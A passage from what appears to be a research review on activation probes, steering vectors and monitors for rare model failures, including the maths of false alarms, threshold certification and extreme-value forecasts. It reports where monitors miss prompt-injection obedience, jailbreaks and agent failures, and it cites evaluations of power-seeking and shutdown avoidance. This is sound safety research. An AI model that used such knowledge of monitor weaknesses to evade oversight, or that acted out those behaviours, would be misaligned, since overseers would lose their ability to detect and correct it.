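| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal method by 0.042 on average when the language changed. This gain is statistically significant but much smaller than the largest gains in Huang and colleagues' experiments. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

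Predicting from one benchmark to another was harder. Campos and colleagues trained predictors on short algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen, every trained predictor scored between 0.453 and 0.485, worse than guessing and worse than the model's confidence (0.552). When trained on the practical tasks and tested on the puzzles, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, about level with confidence at 0.669.

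For Qwen, the subspace learned by the causal search scored 0.70 to 0.75 in new languages, while random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer dimensions. For gpt-oss, the search worked best in layers 17 to 21, where 91% to 95% of swaps produced the intended verdict. Yet value probing on those subspaces scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than on random ones. Prediction was better at two earlier layers, where only 54% to 64% of swaps succeeded.

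The code experiment's results may be weaker partly because a verdict is the end of a calculation rather than a step in it. In PriceTag, a blurred value for L indicates that a necessary check has gone wrong. In the code experiment, a clear value indicates only that the verdict is firm, and a firm verdict can still be wrong.

The predictors also learned more about the problems than about the programs. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts on programs written for the same problem, all the trained predictors for Qwen scored about 0.62 in new languages. Most of the causal methods' advantage therefore came from recognizing problems on which the model is an unreliable judge. Reading the problem alone may be enough to do some of this. In a related test, the researchers predicted whether the program itself was correct, using a probe on the model's activation before it had written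 any code. For Qwen, this probe scored 0.891 in the same language, against 0.886 for a probe that also had access to the program. For gpt-oss, it scored much lower, at 0.720 against 0.851. The researchers report this comparison for the correctness of programs but not of verdicts.

### Changing, using and predicting a behavior

The results for gpt-oss show why it helps to separate three claims about a direction in a model:

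| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The direction can change the behavior | Adding it changes what the model does, and random directions of similar strength do not |
| The model normally uses the direction | Removing it changes what the model would otherwise have done |
| Natural variation along the direction predicts the behavior | Measurements on unaltered runs match the outcomes on new inputs |

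For claims about changing and using a behavior, the evidence follows definitions in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026), a study of how models reason in less common languages. It defines a set of features as sufficient if activating them improves reasoning, necessary if suppressing them worsens it, and specific if matched random features don't have the same effect. An interchange intervention is usually evidence that a subspace can control an answer, but Campos and colleagues point out that the inserted values may act through pathways the model does not normally use.

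A direction can also predict an outcome that it does not control. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. None of seven ways of choosing a steering direction consistently changed how often the model succeeded, although the evaluations were small. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that removing a subspace that encodes whether a model's answer is correct changed only 1.5% of predictions, so the models barely relied on that subspace.

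A feature that responds strongly to one thing does not necessarily have a strong effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten features that respond to particular first names. The three most selective features had the smallest effects when the researchers removed them. Across all ten, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which could be due to chance with so few features.

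### Jailbreaks and the assistant's character

Kirch and colleagues' nonlinear jailbreak probes support the claim about changing behavior but not the one about prediction, since they could steer a model's compliance but not forecast whether an unfamiliar type of attack would succeed. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis falls in between, because steering along it reduced jailbreaks and a model's natural position on it predicted later harm moderately well. Strong control and moderate prediction are compatible. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is

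y = 3a + b

where a is its position along a direction and b stands for everything else. Across ordinary conversations, a has a standard deviation of 0.5 and b, which is unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 2. Steering that adds 2 to a raises y by 6, far outside its usual range, since the standard deviation of y is 2.5. But natural variation in a accounts for only 36% of the variance in y, a correlation of 0.6. Steering can push a model much further along a direction than ordinary conversations do, so it reveals little about how much the direction matters in normal use.

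Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the best direction for reading a property is also the best one for changing it. They built a family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, such as true and false answers. Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. Lowering λ makes w give less weight to entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

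A probe can separate two groups better by giving less weight to noisy entries. Suppose the groups' means differ by 2 in each of two entries, which are independent and normally distributed within each group, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The mean difference (2, 2) separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.81. The direction (2, 0.22), which mostly ignores the noisier second entry, reaches 0.93.

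Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared steering directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that stronger steering alone could not explain a better result. In all six combinations of model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. When they repeated the analysis at ten depths, this held in 59 of 60 combinations. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference, but for sentiment the two worked about equally well.

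Persona vectors, the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis are all mean differences. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the mean difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89, while the best probe scored 0.96 to 0.98. A researcher who chooses a direction because it steers well may therefore get a weaker predictor than they could have built from the same activations. However, Sadeghi and Becker measured how well the directions classify existing text, and their truthfulness training and test data came from the same benchmark. A probe that discounts noisy entries in the activations could lose its advantage on unfamiliar data, where other entries may be noisy.

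Similarly, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found directions for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion, worked well as probes but less well for steering.

### Which traits persona vectors can steer

Researchers often check a persona vector by steering with it, so it matters whether this check works equally well for all traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, carried out the broadest audit so far, with 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They measured how strongly each model showed a trait without steering, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much the score rose when they added 2.5 times the trait's vector. They averaged the results over several layers and sorted the traits into three groups:

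- A trait is natural if the model already scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- It is steerable if the model scores below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points.
- It is intractable if the model scores below 70 and steering adds little, or if the researchers cannot build a usable vector.

| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B (steerable / natural / intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (steerable / natural / intractable) |
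|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct as a therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The gpt-oss column omits evil because the model refused to write the examples used to build the vector. The model may still have an evil direction, since a vector from a less restricted version of it did raise the trait.

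Exaggeration, made-up facts and flattery were among the traits that steering increased most. Steering barely changed qualities that developers train for, such as patience with a child or focus on a goal. In gpt-oss, adding the vector for humor even lowered the humor score by 27 points.

A small response to steering has several possible explanations, and only some of them count against the vector. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, a study of steering with personality vectors, report scores for ten traits at different strengths. Three of them show the range:

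| Trait | Without steering | Vector added once | Vector added twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

Adding the dependability vector seems to do nothing because the model already scores near the top of the scale. Subtracting it lowered the score to 68.9, so the vector does influence the behavior. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically subtract vectors, so they may have missed a similar effect for some of their natural traits. The self-interest score had plenty of room to rise but hardly moved, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

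Another possibility is that the trait has no single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares datasets of different behaviors by how closely each example's activation difference aligns with the dataset's average. Steering worked better on datasets with closer alignment. When the differences point in many directions, their average describes few examples well, and a forecast based on it would probably be less accurate too.

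The audit also lacks a comparison with random vectors, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model in any direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that random directions can have such an effect. When they steered three models toward admitting ignorance, the models declined 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions they had been getting wrong with inconsistent answers. A random direction with the same side effect on neutral text raised that share by 1 to 9 points. In the audit, gpt-oss-20b judged the answers, including its own.

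Zeng and colleagues could guess most of their labels without steering. They guessed "natural" if the model's ordinary answers scored at least 70 for a trait, and otherwise "steerable" unless the model refused to produce examples of it. These guesses matched the full audit for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. Some of the agreement follows from the definitions, which use the same cutoff of 70. The audit did not test whether projections onto the 53 vectors predict how the unsteered models behave, so the vector for a trait that resists steering might still forecast that trait.

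## Rare behavior: what audits of alarms and probability theory show

Many of the experiments so far tested their predictors on data in which the behavior was common, often occurring in exactly half of the cases. In normal use, the failures that worry developers are rare. Nearly all the alarms from a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can then be false, because there are so many more harmless cases that it could flag by mistake.

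### Why most alarms about rare behavior are false

Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, depends on recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate π, which is how often the behavior occurs among all cases. Among N cases, πN are real and the alarm flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and the alarm flags f(1 − π)N of those. Therefore

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

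Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, completes 1,000 runs and fails in 5% of them. An alarm with 63% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 32 of the 50 failures and 95 of the 950 successes, so its precision is about 0.25. If only 1% of runs fail, the same alarm flags 6 of the 10 failures and 99 of the 990 successes, and its precision is 0.06. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases because it separates failures from successes equally well.

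Dividing genuine alarms by false ones gives a simpler formula:

genuine alarms / false alarms = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

For a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 cases, π / (1 − π) is 1/9,999. The alarm in the example has r / f = 6.3, so it would raise about 1,600 false alarms for every genuine one. The table shows the false-positive rate it would need instead if recall stayed at 63%.

| Base rate | For half of alarms to be genuine | For one alarm in ten to be genuine |
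|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.64% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.063% | 0.57% |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.0063% | 0.057% |

In the last row, an operator who wants half of all alarms to be genuine can allow at most one false alarm in about 16,000 harmless cases. Real detectors usually lose recall as the operator raises the threshold, so the true requirement is stricter.

### Agents that fail without an error

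The recall and false-positive rate in this example come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database is in the right state at the end. Many failures produce no error message. In one, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

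Their detector needs no examples of failure. They record the activation at the last token before each of the agent's actions. From successful runs alone, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every entry in the activation. The score of a step is its typical distance from that mean:

z = |(h − μ) / σ| / √d

The step score divides each entry's difference from μ by that entry's σ. If μ = (2, 1) and σ = (1, 2), the activation (5, 1) is three standard deviations away in the first entry and none in the second, so its step score is 3 / √2 ≈ 2.1. A run's score is its highest step score. Because the detector scores finished runs, it detects failures and does not forecast them, but precision is calculated the same way for a forecast.

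Failing runs tend to be longer, so Naagarajan and Streif compared the activations with transcript length and other simple predictors. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, and 64 of its 660 runs succeeded.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text's embedding from successful runs | 0.551 |
| A language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |

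Run length is an unstable predictor of failure. Its AUROC was 0.740 on airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. Length also accounts for part of the activations' predictive performance, since their AUROC fell to 0.679 after the researchers statistically removed its effect.

The text embedding scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer but only 0.547 when an open model did, while the activations scored 0.781 and 0.810, respectively. The activations were worse at detecting failures in runs without any tool error, where their AUROC was 0.624.

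The precision figures come from a smaller set of 165 runs and from a version of the detector that combines activations, text and tool errors. Its precision there was 0.98, because 87% of the runs were failures. Naagarajan and Streif used the formula to estimate that precision would be 0.25 at a 5% failure rate and 0.06 at a 1% failure rate. With a threshold that allows 5% false positives, recall drops to 58%, and precision at those failure rates rises to 0.38 and 0.10. These estimates are rough because the set contains only 21 successful runs, so a 10% false-positive rate amounts to about two false alarms.

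A reviewer who receives an alarm also needs to know where in the run to look, and the activations were worse at finding the decisive step than a rule that always picks the last step. On airline tasks, the step with the most unusual activation matched the labelled decisive step 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the last step. On retail tasks, the figures were 12% and 96%. The last-step rule does well because most failing agents stop too early. Such a run has no step at which failure became unavoidable, so the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

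### High AUROC, missed cases

Gao audited activation monitors on four benchmarks. For each, he used separate harmless data to set a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% or 10%, then applied it to the test data. The comparator uses only what is visible at the same moment: word patterns and, on every benchmark except the first, forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The table shows results for the comparator alone and with activations added.

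| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text only | AUROC, with activations | Detected at 5% budget, text only | Detected at 5% budget, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction (AgentDojo) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
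| Whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor missed more than a third of the high-stakes inputs despite an AUROC of 0.957. A few harmless inputs with high scores can force the threshold above the scores of many high-stakes ones, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.94 and zero recall.

Some of the shortfall comes from conservative thresholds. The false-positive rates on the test data were 0.7% for high-stakes inputs and 2.4% for refusals, so thresholds set to reach the allowed 5% would have caught more. In the refusal benchmark, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the monitor still caught 70.7% of refusals, compared with 62.3% for text alone.

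The first two rows are also good evidence for using activations. On high-stakes inputs, adding them raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but detection by 26 percentage points, so comparing AUROCs can hide a large practical advantage. A probe with a lower AUROC can also detect more at a given budget. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe specifically to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse.

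AgentDojo is the benchmark that most resembles a safety forecast. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B reads a tool result containing an attacker's hidden instruction. Just before the agent's next move, the monitor must predict whether the agent will follow the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times, with some randomness in each attempt. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 across single attempts, but at the threshold for the 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases with at least one unsafe attempt.

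A like-for-like comparison would show a smaller contrast, because the AUROC ranks single attempts and the zero is a count of cases with ten attempts each. There were also 38 positive cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and the average activation was a secondary measure. But the main probe, which used the last token, caught only two of the 38, and neither text nor activations gave a usable alarm at 5%.

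### How false alarms accumulate over a task

An agent gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a harmless task has a probability p of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% per step, the chance of at least one occurrence is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% over ten steps, p would have to be about 0.5%.

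Steps in the same task are rarely independent. With a 5% false alarm rate per step, the rate per task is also 5% if the same harmless feature of a task triggers the alarm at every step. If false alarms never occur twice in the same task, the rate per task reaches 50% over ten steps. The operator can't tell from the rate per step where in this range a monitor falls, so they have to measure false alarms per task. Naagarajan and Streif do this by taking the highest score in each run and setting the threshold on those scores.

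A threshold for whole tasks has to be higher, because the highest of ten harmless scores is usually higher than a single one. In Gao's AgentDojo data, the text-only monitor caught 36% of the positive cases at the 5% budget when he counted only the first attempt at each case and reset the threshold. It caught 19% with three attempts, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The 36% is based on only 14 positive cases, but the catch rate fell each time he counted more attempts. A developer who tests a monitor on single attempts and then lets the agent retry should expect a different result.

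### How many harmless cases a threshold requires

Suppose an operator collects m harmless cases, sets the threshold at the highest score among them, and wants to be 95% sure that the true false-positive rate is at most α. Consider the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every one of the m cases falls below that score, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. This probability must be at most 5%:

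m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

For α = 5%, the result is 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases. With 58 cases, the chance that the threshold is too low is still 5.1%. The number of cases needed grows quickly at the low rates required for rare behavior.

| False-positive rate to certify | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

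Even the last row would not be enough for the behavior that occurs once in 10,000 cases. To certify the 0.0063% in the earlier table, the operator would need about 47,000 harmless cases. Ten attempts at one task count as one case because they are not independent.

These minimum numbers allow only a threshold at the highest harmless score, which may miss most real cases. More data allow a lower threshold. At the 5% budget, Gao had to use the highest score for high-stakes inputs, where he had 69 harmless cases, but could use the twelfth-highest for refusals, where he had 372. For ST-WebAgentBench he had 23, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so he set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so reporting its false-positive rate as zero would have been true but meaningless. By the same standard, the 21 successful runs behind Naagarajan and Streif's precision figures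 are too few to certify their 10% rate.

The certificate also assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the cases the operator collected. On AgentDojo, Gao had 100 harmless cases, enough to certify a threshold for the 10% budget. On the test data, the monitors that use activations raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases. If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of at least 18.7% would have had a probability below 0.2%. False alarms were also unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

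### When a probability means what it says

A probe also produces a probability, which an operator might use directly, for example to decide which conversations to review first or how much review each deserves. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a probe gives each of 100 conversations a probability of about 30% and 50 of them are positive, it underestimates the risk. AUROC doesn't reveal this error because it depends only on how the conversations are ranked, and halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged.

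McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, examined the calibration of the kind of monitor in the first row of Gao's table. An interaction is high-stakes if the text indicates it might lead to significant harm, for example when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice. The team trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets that included medical notes, mental health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and people checked a sample of its labels.

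The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model reading the text detected 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

The probes mostly underestimated how often cases were high-stakes, relative to GPT-4o's labels. Their calibration curves, which plot the actual share of high-stakes cases against the predicted probability, lay mostly above the line of perfect agreement. Calibration was worst on the mental health posts and on a set of conversations between doctors and patients, though the result for the conversations may be noise, since there are only 86 of them. The probes also ranked the mental health posts poorly, and McKenzie and colleagues conclude that they had not properly learned what high stakes means there.

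These curves describe test sets in which half of the conversations were high-stakes, so they don't apply directly to real traffic. For example, 100 conversations had a stated probability of 30% and an actual rate of 50%. Because the data was balanced, that 50% rate means high- and low-stakes conversations were equally likely to get this score. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the actual rate among conversations with this score falls to 1%. The probe would still output 30%, which would now be a large overestimate instead of an underestimate. An operator who knows the real base rate can correct for this, provided that high- and low-stakes conversations each still get the scores they did in the test.

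Training a probe on examples from the setting where it will run can improve it. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes further on small samples from four of the test collections, using conversations that were not in the test sets. As few as 32 samples raised the average AUROC, and with more samples the probes outperformed the best language model that relied on prompting alone. The original synthetic data still helped when 256 samples were available. A higher AUROC means better ranking, which does not by itself make the probabilities accurate.

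Even a small sample of rare behavior can be hard to collect. Half of the 32 samples were high-stakes. To find 16 examples of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a developer would have to search about 160,000 conversations.

### False-positive rates in developers' systems

Probes that run on real traffic need much lower false-positive rates than most academic tests use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports how well Google's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares two of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text itself. One of the probes was designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs.

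| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 20.7% |

The low rates in the first column partly result from how the researchers set the thresholds. Because real attacks are very rare, they gave errors on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and errors on harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach worked, a weight of 2. If one request in 10,000 were a plain attack and the rest were ordinary, about 8% of the AlphaEvolve probe's alarms would be genuine, compared with 1.3% of the selected probe's. If one request in a hundred were a harmless security question, those questions would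 add about 50% more false alarms, all of them for people who work on or study security.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an Anthropic system that combines probes with separate classifiers to block jailbreaks aimed at information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it on production traffic without acting on its decisions, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, whereas Anthropic's earlier system had refused 0.38%. Since the 0.05% includes any real attacks, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. If one exchange in 10,000 were a real attack and the system caught them all, one in five of the exchanges it flagged would be a real attack.

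Production traffic can't show how many attacks the system misses, because nobody knows how many attacks are in the traffic. To find out, Anthropic relied on people paid to try to break the system. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, none found a method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Both companies' systems detect harmful text that is already there, in the request or in the answer as the model writes it. Forecasting from the prompt has the added difficulty that the outcome may depend on chance. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt one time in ten, an alarm on that prompt will be wrong nine times in ten, however good the probe is.

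### What a second check can repair

Low precision matters less if an alarm only prompts a human review. In the example with 1,000 runs and 50 failures, the alarm flags 127 runs, and a person who reviews them finds 32 failures. Reviewing 127 randomly chosen runs would find about six. With ten failures in 1,000 runs, reviewing the 105 flagged runs finds six of the failures, while reviewing 105 randomly chosen runs would find about one. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human review.

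The closer look can also be automatic. For example, a probe could screen a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a slower, more accurate classifier could check only the requests the probe flags.

| Stage | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90% | 5% | 90 of 100 | 49,995 of 999,900 | 0.2% |
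| Classifier, on flagged requests | 90% | 0.1% | 81 of 90 | 50 of 49,995 | 62% |

Each of the probe's alarms is almost useless on its own, but together they reduce the classifier's work by 95%. If the classifier uses as much compute as the model that answers the requests, and the probe uses almost none, monitoring increases total compute by about 5% instead of 100%.

Developers report such savings. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, a small classifier screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. Together with other improvements, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with running a single large classifier on everything. In Google's version, the probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the test data, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the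 cost, although the margins of error are wide.

The arithmetic in the table depends on the two stages making different mistakes. The harmless requests that reach the classifier are ones the probe has already flagged, so they are likely to be harder to classify than average. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them instead of 0.1%, it raises 1,000 false alarms and precision falls from 62% to 7%. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that the mistakes do differ. When they averaged a probe's scores with a language model's for the cases where the probe was least certain, the result was often better than either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. Their probe, for instance, rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes once they removed the word "emergency". A classifier that takes the whole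 sentence into account should easily dismiss such an alarm.

A second check cannot recover what the first one misses, so in the example, ten harmful requests never reach the classifier. The operator should therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for a first screen, since their probes catch far more high-stakes cases at those rates than at 1%.

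The second check must also distinguish real cases from false ones, which is difficult for some failures. On τ-bench, the language model that judged finished runs did no better than chance, because success depended on the database and a successful run could end with the same polite transfer as a failed one. Sending flagged runs to that judge would have used more compute without improving accuracy, whereas a person with access to the database could settle each case. A simple way to check a forecast is often to let the model answer and read the answer before anyone else does. That works for a chatbot's reply, but not for an agent whose next action can't be undone.

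Even with two good checks, the precision of a two-stage system depends on the base rate. If harmful requests occur once in 100,000 instead of once in 10,000, precision falls from 62% to 14%. The operator can measure what share of alarms are genuine once the system is running, but a developer who has never seen the behavior has to estimate its rate some other way before release.

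## Extrapolation from output probabilities: behavior too rare to appear in tests

A developer who sees no failures in testing can still put a limit on the failure rate, with the same calculation that certifies an alarm's false-positive rate. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level makes the chance of n clean trials 5%:

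(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million would take 30 million clean trials. Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or higher, which is the limit that 100,000 clean conversations would support. A behavior just below that rate would still appear about 30 times in a million conversations.

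This calculation uses only whether each trial failed. A test gives more information if it also measures how close the model came to failing.

### The riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure rare behavior by a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to the query shows the behavior. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so a model might comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 answers on average, which gives the request an elicitation probability of 0.001. A tester who samples one answer will almost certainly see a refusal, and so can't distinguish this request from one the model always refuses.

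Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, want to know how high these will be among far more queries than they can test. They first convert each probability p to a score that spreads out the small values:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which hydrologists estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues expect here, named after Emil Gumbel, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

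ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S = 1/n:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the highest expected score by the same amount. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and the eight between them lie on the line. This gives a = −8.0 and b = −22.4, and the line predicts:

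| Queries | Highest expected score | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (within the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

If the developer had read one answer to each test query, they would probably have seen no harmful answers. But among 100,000 queries, the riskiest one should produce a harmful answer about one time in 50, and a user who sent it 50 times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting one.

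Harm can also come from many queries that each carry very little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this chance as well as the share of queries above a given elicitation probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested two kinds of behavior. The first was giving instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, in response to queries written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. The second was choosing a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or the model copying itself elsewhere. For these questions, they varied the system prompt, which gave the model a job and a personality.

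They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends the curve. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
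| Dangerous instructions: chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these large errors must involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute difference was below 0.02. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

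In most of the experiments on dangerous instructions, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence or of a keyword in it, which takes a single run of the model. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so they also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers per query and counting those that contained the keyword. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed 0.5.

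The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tested that many queries directly. They chose this size because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive. They expect the same line to hold at that scale, but these experiments can't confirm it.

### When deployment contains something the tests did not

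The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study cases where they differ. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 test queries, suppose that one query in 20,000 contains an unusual attack that works 60% of the time. The test has a 95% chance of including none of these, while 100,000 deployment queries would include about five. If the test includes none, the forecast for the riskiest query would still be 2.1%, and a better curve would not help because the test scores would contain no information about the attack.

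In this example, both sets of queries come from the same distribution, but the test is too small to include the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that this is enough to make the forecast far too low. They also found the problem in real user messages, using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others, although they had split the prompts at random and the second set was only eight times as large.

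Forecasts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of fitting the line tends to overestimate when the tail really is straight, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

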